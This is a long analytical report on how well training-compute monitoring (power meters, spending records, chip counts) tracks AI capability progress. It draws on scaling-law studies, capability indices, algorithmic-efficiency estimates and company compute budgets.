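Suppose a meter correctly detects training at a site with 100,000 H100s, and the signal lasts for 100 days. An observer could infer more than from the site's capacity alone: a training run of up to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP had probably taken place, and the signal would show when it started and ended. For Llama 3.1 405B, a meter could have measured the length of the run without Meta's disclosure, and would have first detected training months before the release. But someone has to install the meter, so the early warning would go to an inspector, a utility or the operator, not the public.

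The size of the run would be less certain, because several consecutive smaller runs could produce the same signal and energy use is only a rough guide to the number of operations. The alarm would not identify the model either. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier puts a small adjustment to a 4-billion-parameter model in the same category as any other training. Kimpson's monitor flagged a run in which the software discarded every update, so the model learned nothing.

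The biggest limitation for judging AI progress is that successful and unsuccessful methods can use the same power. Even a perfect detector of training would have been misleading about GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the same way as a count of their pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because it consists largely of inference. A developer can generate the model's attempts at a task on one group of chips and update the parameters on another. A classifier monitoring the chips that generate attempts would correctly report inference, even though the work was making the model more capable. If the same chips did both jobs, each cycle might take much longer than the one-second cycle the facility meter is designed to find, because some attempts take minutes.

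Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, so their error rates don't apply to it. This gap matters more now that developers put more of their compute into post-training. Inference can also contribute to progress by producing training data or running AI agents that do research. A company whose agents did most of its research could have a power trace much like that of a company that mainly served customers.

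## Studies comparing training compute with measured capability

Training compute predicts capability well among models built with the same methods, but much less well across developers and years. This limits how much outsiders could learn about AI progress from even a complete record of the world's training runs.

### What scaling laws predict

The best-established link is between compute and loss, a model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the standard equation in 2022, and Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, restate it with different symbols:

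L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants, which researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because the next word of a text can't always be predicted. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little data.

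Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, a and b, were both around 0.3, so ten times as many parameters halve the second term and ten times as many tokens halve the third. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so halving both terms takes 100 times the compute, and halving them again takes another factor of 100. The equation also gives the best split of a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used.

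Scaling laws work well for predicting the loss of a larger model from smaller ones trained the same way, but they don't predict which abilities the larger model will have or when a given ability will appear. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with proving theorems, so a small fall in loss could accompany a large improvement in mathematics or none at all.

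Test scores also rise unevenly. A model usually scores near zero on a hard test until it is almost good enough, then improves quickly and levels off near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that forecasting is especially hard before this rapid improvement begins. The equation also leaves out post-training and any extra computing a model does while answering. Outsiders seldom have the loss figures for a frontier model, although OpenAI published some of its own in November 2026.

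Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators can still use training compute as a rough sign of a model's capabilities and risks. They consider this link to capabilities and risks the most important feature of compute for regulation, and perhaps the most controversial. They accept that compute would become less useful if scaling laws stopped holding.

### Compute and test scores across models

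A single test is a poor measure of long-term progress because the best models soon score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many tests. Its original method, which Ho and colleagues describe, fits this equation to published results:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is now the benchmark's difficulty rather than the number of tokens, and α sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they took.

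Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the time people take to do software tasks that an AI model can complete about half the time.

The calculation uses no information about compute, so any relationship with compute comes from the test results. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. The average gain works out at about 9 points on the published scale within three families of Meta's Llama models. It is about 12 across all models with compute estimates, probably because newer models tend to use better methods as well as more compute.

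Training compute tracks capability most closely within a single model family. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used a similar combined measure of capability and found that training compute accounted for more than 90% of its variation within each model family they examined.

Mertens and colleagues collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models from many developers, released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute alone explained 32% of the variation in scores. Compute, developer and period of release together explained 53%. On average, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

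Models trained with the same amount of compute had widely varying scores. Even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Some of this variation may reflect the choice of models. Mertens and colleagues took 770 models from one public leaderboard, but these came from only 211 base models, and many were modifications made by other people. Modified versions have almost the same training compute as the original but can score quite differently.

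Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best-scoring models' performance to compute. This is the strongest statistical evidence for watching large training runs, but it relies on very few models. The calculation compares Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, with GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That estimate is probably much too high, because it is four times the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a year and a half later.

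A lower estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute would weaken the result without overturning it. Mertens and colleagues measure an improvement of 2.5 units of log-odds between the two models. They attribute a gain of 2.9 to compute, partly offset by a net negative effect from other factors. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute they assumed, the same formula would give 2.1. They also found that compute had a weaker effect among the largest models from major developers. Combining that weaker effect with the lower estimate gives 1.3, about half of the improvement. Compute was probably still the biggest single factor, and it remained so when they repeated the analysis without the outside estimates.

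Missing data is a more basic problem. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lacked compute estimates. A commenter in the launch discussion, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index ECI*, suggests that compute figures are especially scarce for recent closed models. Most of the evidence on how compute relates to capability therefore comes from models that are open, older or behind the frontier.

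### Faster progress since 2024

The best score on the index has risen faster since the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the reasoning frontier had advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier, non-reasoning models. (In November it adopted a new statistical method for the index, so current scores may differ slightly from those given here.)

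The first evidence of an acceleration was weaker. Epoch AI had reported that growth nearly doubled around April 2024, a few months before o1-preview. Ho and colleagues found a similar break, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of tests on simulated data that had none.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is more convincing because it tests several explanations on four measures of progress. It fits different curves to the early data and checks how well each predicts later results. For three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score), separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. On these measures, reasoning models made an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. It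 showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data.

Epoch AI suggests three causes for the acceleration: more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and the reasoning text itself. All three became common within a few months, so their effects can't be separated in the data. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on those subjects, so progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much.

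The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the acceleration could be an artifact of measurement. Benchmarks change in response to the models they test, so the index and the time horizon could share the same distortion. Ho and colleagues checked for one distortion by comparing scores on benchmarks that leading companies advertise with scores on others. Models scored about 3 index points higher on the advertised benchmarks, a difference within the range expected by chance. This is some evidence against large-scale gaming of benchmarks, but it can't show that 10 points represent the same improvement at every level.

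If the acceleration is real, training compute tracked it poorly. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for frontier training compute since 2020, about fivefold a year, while the pace of capability improvement more than doubled. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1, which took only a small amount of extra training compute. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. o1 also used more compute on each answer, which requires chips but would not appear in a count of training compute.

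### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

To estimate how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves, Ho and colleagues used another simple equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability a model gains from more of it, and b represents the quality of the developer's methods. They first estimated k from families of models that differed mainly in size, which gave an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for each model and measured how quickly it rose among the most capable ones. The increase was 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

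e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Allowing for the statistical error in each case, the full range is 1 to 50. Two other versions of the calculation gave 2.7 and 20. Developers adopted better methods while buying more chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each.

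Most earlier work measured how much compute was needed to reach a fixed pretraining loss. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this amount had fallen about 22,000-fold over a decade, or 2.7-fold a year. The commonly quoted figure of threefold a year comes from this estimate.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines which innovations produced the gain. In very small training runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together made training only about 8 times as efficient. At the scale of 2023's models, the combined gain was about 3,360-fold, because some methods help more as training runs grow. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 72% of that gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data. A steady annual rate can be misleading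 because much of the gain came from these two changes.

Mertens and colleagues separated progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of individual developers. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last periods in their data, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Nearly all of this gain came between the first and second periods, and almost none between the second and third.

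### Why catching up looks faster than frontier progress

Estimates of how quickly other developers can match an old result are much higher. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that used less compute to reach about the same capability as an earlier one. The required compute fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives estimates from 16 to 60 and an overall estimate of 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

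In Mertens and colleagues' data, shared methods improved 7.5-fold, while the compute used to train the smallest model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers. It fell 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

One reason for the difference is the starting point. The first model to reach a score is rarely efficient, because its developer was trying to make the best model possible. Ho and colleagues give the extreme case of GPT-5, which came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold a year, which is far too high to be a credible estimate of progress in algorithms.

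Developers trying to match an earlier result also know that it is possible, and often roughly how to achieve it. They can train on a stronger model's answers, concentrate on the skills that the test measures, or use more compute when answering. Researchers then pick the successful attempt that used the least training compute. All of this reduces the training compute needed to match an old score, but much of it wouldn't help anyone build a model better than the current best.

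| Study | What it measures | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Reaching a fixed pretraining loss | About 2.7-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | The same, at the scale of 2023 models | About 2.3-fold, if spread over a decade |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Progress among the most capable models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
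| Ho and colleagues | Matching an earlier model | 10-fold (range 2 to 400) |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Matching an earlier model | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The first two estimates are low partly because they leave out post-training. Catch-up estimates are better for judging when others could build something like today's best model, while frontier estimates are better for judging how much the leaders could gain without more compute.

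### An example of falling compute requirements

If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, matching its capability would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now and 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years from now. The table converts these amounts into the number of H100s needed for a 100-day run at 40% utilization, and also shows the results if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

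| Years later | Compute at 3× a year | H100s needed | Compute at 6× a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

Even at the slower rate, a site too small for satellites to detect reliably (under about 10,000 H100s) could match this model after one year. At the faster rate, matching it would take only about 130 chips after three years.

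Efficiency gains make a fixed amount of compute more productive. Analysts express this as effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years from now would have an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by today's standards. If training compute also kept growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year.

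### Whether compute still ranks developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) responds to this problem by distinguishing two effects of greater efficiency. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that every developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has. Because of the performance effect, a compute count could still identify the likely leaders.

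In Ho and colleagues' equation, if two developers have equally good methods, the difference in capability between their models is k × ln(F₁/F₂), which depends only on the ratio of their compute. Improving both developers' methods equally does not change this gap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the gap could widen, because some innovations help more in larger training runs.

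But a compute advantage gives a developer only a modest lead. At 9 index points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer with ten times its rival's compute would be about eight months ahead, since the reasoning frontier advances by 14 points a year.

Differences in method can greatly change how much capability a developer gets from the same compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Microsoft's estimate comes mostly from small models, so it doesn't mean that Microsoft could have built the best large one. The leading companies also have similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost completely, so chip counts can't be used to rank the two companies.

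The argument is therefore most useful for separating developers whose compute differs by a factor of ten or more, and less useful for ranking those in the leading group. It also doesn't help with a capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, because other developers will eventually reach that level too. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept this, and recommend that governments use the leaders' head start to prepare for the capability to spread.

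### Distillation and smaller models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can learn in a short training run what the teacher needed a very long run to learn. Counts of the student's training compute usually leave out the teacher's, so distilled models look unusually efficient.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, but companies often don't say which models they distilled. Even OpenAI's o3, which had the top index score when it was released, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models lowered the estimated efficiency gain only from sixfold to fivefold a year.

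Distillation makes a developer's chips a less reliable guide to what its models can do, since the teacher model may belong to another developer. But distillation is mainly a way of catching up, because a developer that relied entirely on a rival's model would have trouble overtaking that rival.

Small models follow the frontier fairly closely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. It scored 145 on the index, a level the frontier had reached about a year earlier. The real lag may be longer, because there is some evidence that developers of open models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively.

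### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer getting strong results from relatively little compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the index, compared with Llama's 129. Epoch AI credits a technique that reduced the memory needed to keep track of earlier text, an improved mixture-of-experts design, and training the model to predict several tokens at once.

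A month later, DeepSeek used V3 as the base for its reasoning model, R1. Many observers thought R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had released in full five weeks before. R1 now scores about 3 points lower than o1 on the index. The table gives the time between each DeepSeek release and the first model from any company to score at least as high, calculated from Epoch AI's data.

| DeepSeek model | Release | Index score | First model at that level | Lag |
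|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini | 3.5 months |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 month |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 months |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |
| V4 Pro (August version) | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6 months |

These lags are approximate because the 90% ranges for most of the recent scores extend about 2 points in each direction, which is nearly two months of progress at the current rate. Even so, R1 looks like an exception.

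The longer lags since then are what Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument implies for a developer with less compute, but they don't prove it, because American companies may also have improved their methods faster or shared less about them. Part of the reason R1 followed o1 so quickly is that reasoning training was new and still took little compute, so a shortage of chips mattered less than usual.

### The compute behind new algorithms

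Barnett's catalog of 36 pretraining innovations is the best evidence that the research behind efficiency gains usually leaves no visible trace that would let outsiders anticipate them. About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s. The catalog includes DeepSeek's three techniques. The published experiments behind the memory-saving technique took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which 45 H100s could do in 100 days. The experiments behind the other two were of similar size.

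The most compute-intensive entry in the catalog is a 2024 paper on predicting several tokens at once. Its experiments took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Some innovations need many chips but only for a short time. The clearest examples are methods for spreading a training run across a large cluster, which researchers can test without training a whole model. Even so, among the entries for which Barnett could find the hardware, none used more than the equivalent of about 500 H100s. That is a twentieth of what satellites can reliably detect, and most developers would run such experiments in data centers they already had. Tests at full scale would be hard to distinguish from ordinary training.

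A developer also doesn't have to invent most of the methods it uses. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, only 5 came from DeepSeek, and the rest came from researchers elsewhere, including at American companies. He suspects that even this count overstates DeepSeek's share, because companies tend to cite their own work. Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

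## Spending records: how AI companies divide their compute

The published experiments behind a single innovation may need only a few dozen chips, but a leading AI company runs many experiments. Leaked figures and stock market filings suggest that experiments and other preparatory work cost several times as much as the final training runs of its released models. An observer who could see only the final runs would miss most of the compute used to improve AI.

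### OpenAI's compute budget for 2024

OpenAI owned almost no AI chips in 2024, so its payments to cloud companies are a fairly complete record of the compute it used. Epoch AI reconstructed these payments from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was only part of the research cost, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which would make the full research cost $2 billion. It combined research with training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them, and arrived at about $5 billion for research and development and about $2 billion for inference.

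These figures are approximate. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over four years, R&D compute came to $7 billion. The inference figure leaves out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, a post in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, later gave figures from OpenAI's audited accounts of $7.81 billion for R&D in 2024 and $2.65 billion for cost of revenue, which includes running models for customers. Both figures cover more than compute, so they are compatible with Epoch AI's reconstruction but don't confirm it.

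Epoch AI then estimated how much of the R&D compute went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between early 2024 and early 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI put its cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the length of the run at 90 to 165 days, and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With middling values:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 per chip-hour ≈ $390 million

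That is most of the roughly $480 million that Epoch AI estimates for all the final runs together. At 40% utilization, the same chip-hours would produce about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and even the highest estimates of cluster size and duration give only 5.7 × 10²⁶. This is another reason to doubt the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5.

### Final training runs at three companies

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used these disclosures to compare the two companies with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

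| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later, because a company pays for training well before a release. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated the FLOP used to train each model and converted it to dollars:

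cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

They assumed the companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections. They allowed pretraining utilization to range from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost $5 million or $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing them. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only rented compute. If Z.ai did much of its research on its own hardware, the share for final runs was below 12.3%.

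Even with these uncertainties, final runs' shares of R&D compute spending are surprisingly low. They imply that R&D compute cost about ten times as much as final runs at OpenAI, eight times at Z.ai and four times at MiniMax. Cottier and colleagues had estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. Part of the difference is that a company's R&D budget also pays for basic research and for models it never releases.

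Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation because a company pays for a rented chip whether or not the chip is busy. During research, chips sit idle between experiments, after failed jobs and while engineers look for bugs, whereas a final run keeps them working more steadily. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If OpenAI's final runs used chips twice as efficiently as the rest of its R&D, they would account for about 18% of the operations. They would have to be more than nine times as efficient to account for half.

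Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier spend proportionally more on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders' results and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. However, the share Z.ai spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

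### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

Final training runs account for a small part of R&D compute, and the compute they use can fall even as models improve. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, "very likely" used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had not disclosed either figure, and Epoch AI was more confident that GPT-5 used less than about how much less.

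In reinforcement learning, more compute lets a model try more problems, make more attempts at each one and reason for longer. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries, hundreds of attempts may yield only a few successes to learn from. But those successes can teach the model to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, skills it might learn only slowly by predicting text.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods then allowed a developer to cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of better post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.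 The dollar amounts are only illustrative, and Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 suggest a cost nearly twice as high.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company didn't have time. Generating attempts is slower and more expensive with a large model, and so are the experiments needed to make the training work. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

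The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 applies only to their final training runs. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, up from $5 billion, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. How to count the final run is also debatable. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, an analyst could reasonably include part of the compute used to train that model.

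GPT-5 was also part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. The models with the most training compute followed the fivefold trend, but they often weren't the best ones.

### Whether larger runs returned

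Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the pause would be short. By one estimate, developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to match it in eight months. Tripling post-training compute adds only 2% to total compute when post-training is 1% of the total, but doubles total compute when post-training is half of it. Epoch AI therefore expected post-training growth to slow within about a year, and GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

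Very large training runs returned, as forecast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and said it came from the company's largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The reported total of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP is three to four times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI had told Transformer that he didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, so the return may have come slightly early.

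It is less clear whether it happened for the reasons Epoch AI gave. OpenAI's Aidan Clark, quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, said the company used the 100,000 GPUs for pretraining, which supports the idea that pretraining had become worth expanding again. But the company also credits reinforcement learning, and Greg Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Epoch AI's forecast also relied on the new hardware OpenAI was about to receive, including at Stargate Abilene, where OpenAI later trained Astra. In this case, watching construction gave about a year's notice that a much larger run was likely, but it would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.

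### How other computing improves models

Researchers use compute on experiments to find better methods, which improve algorithmic efficiency. They test a change on small models, check whether it still helps on larger ones, and then do trial runs before the final training run. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, described this work as essential before an expensive run, according to Transformer.

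xAI's Grok 4 may show what happens when a company spends heavily on training with weaker methods. Epoch AI puts the cost of training it at around $500 million. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers blame a lack of the algorithmic improvements that its rivals had been investing in.

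Synthetic data is training material that an existing model produces. A developer might have a model write practice problems with several solutions to each, use software to discard the wrong solutions, and train the next model on the rest. A large model that is too slow and expensive to sell widely can still be valuable for distillation into smaller ones.

Inference can improve performance without further training, because a model can reason for longer, try several approaches or divide a problem among several copies of itself. Some inference supports the training of other models. For example, OpenAI told reporters that earlier models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Inference for customers contributes indirectly by earning money for R&D. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on the compute to serve its customers, according to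 Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

No public record separates all of these uses at a frontier company. In 2024, OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside final training runs, a figure that combined experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Dean forecasts that a leading company in 2027 will use about 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and 20% for training runs. The forecast is part of a scenario in which AI has taken over much of the research, so it is mainly useful as an example of how the division could change.

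Even when the FLOP count for reinforcement learning is available, its chip time is hard to estimate. Generating attempts uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges, each operation takes between two and seven times as much chip time as in pretraining. A run could therefore split its FLOP equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning but spend most of its chip-hours on reinforcement learning.

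Inference capacity is growing faster than computing capacity measured in FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Agents' speed depends heavily on how fast chips can read memory and communicate with one another, and newer chips have improved more at these than at arithmetic, which a count in H100-equivalents doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the number of tokens the world could generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, and demand for them about tenfold.

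Not all of the compute in a training project makes the model more capable. Brockman said much of the compute for Astra went to safety and alignment, though he gave no figure.

### How the division has changed since 2024

OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. R&D took nearly three-quarters of the 2024 total and a projected $9 billion, or roughly half, of the 2025 total. On those figures, spending on R&D compute rose 1.8-fold while spending on inference rose about fourfold. The $9 billion projection may be too low, because TechSpot reports from the audited accounts that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, probably mostly for compute.

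Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its stock market prospectus shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware calculated that the share spent on serving customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. After an allowance for free use of Claude, at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, up from just over 50% a year earlier. The filing doesn't divide that 66% further and describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so readers can't tell how much went to final training runs.

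Using growth in total compute to estimate growth in R&D compute would have given too high a figure for OpenAI and too low a figure for Anthropic. OpenAI's total grew 2.4-fold in 2025, but its R&D compute grew more slowly. Anthropic's total grew 3.8-fold between the two half-years, while its R&D spending rose almost fivefold.

The largest training run now seems to be a very small part of a leading company's compute. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that Astra's run lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Infobae doesn't explain how it arrived at the duration, but it is plausible because 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at 40% utilization would do about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 105 days, close to the reported total. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. On those figures, OpenAI's largest training run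 ever cost 1–2% of its 2026 compute budget.

### What outsiders could monitor

An observer who tracked only final training runs would have seen about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. The rest included nearly all of the research that made later runs more productive.

An observer who tracked each company's total compute would see much more, but would not know what the compute was used for. The same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and generate training data at night. A company could also move chips from serving customers to research without changing its total, which matters for treaty proposals that would limit some uses of compute and allow others.

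Defenders of compute monitoring can reply that a company's total compute stays large and visible however the company divides it, because experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data all need chips, buildings and power. Different kinds of evidence about the total can also agree closely. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 as 1.74 million H100-equivalents from the company's power figures and 1.64 million from its spending. Press reports had put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion, and its prospectus listed $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

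The evidence sometimes conflicts. In a memo for investors, OpenAI said Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data center power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, and OpenAI may have had reasons to overstate or understate a rival's resources.

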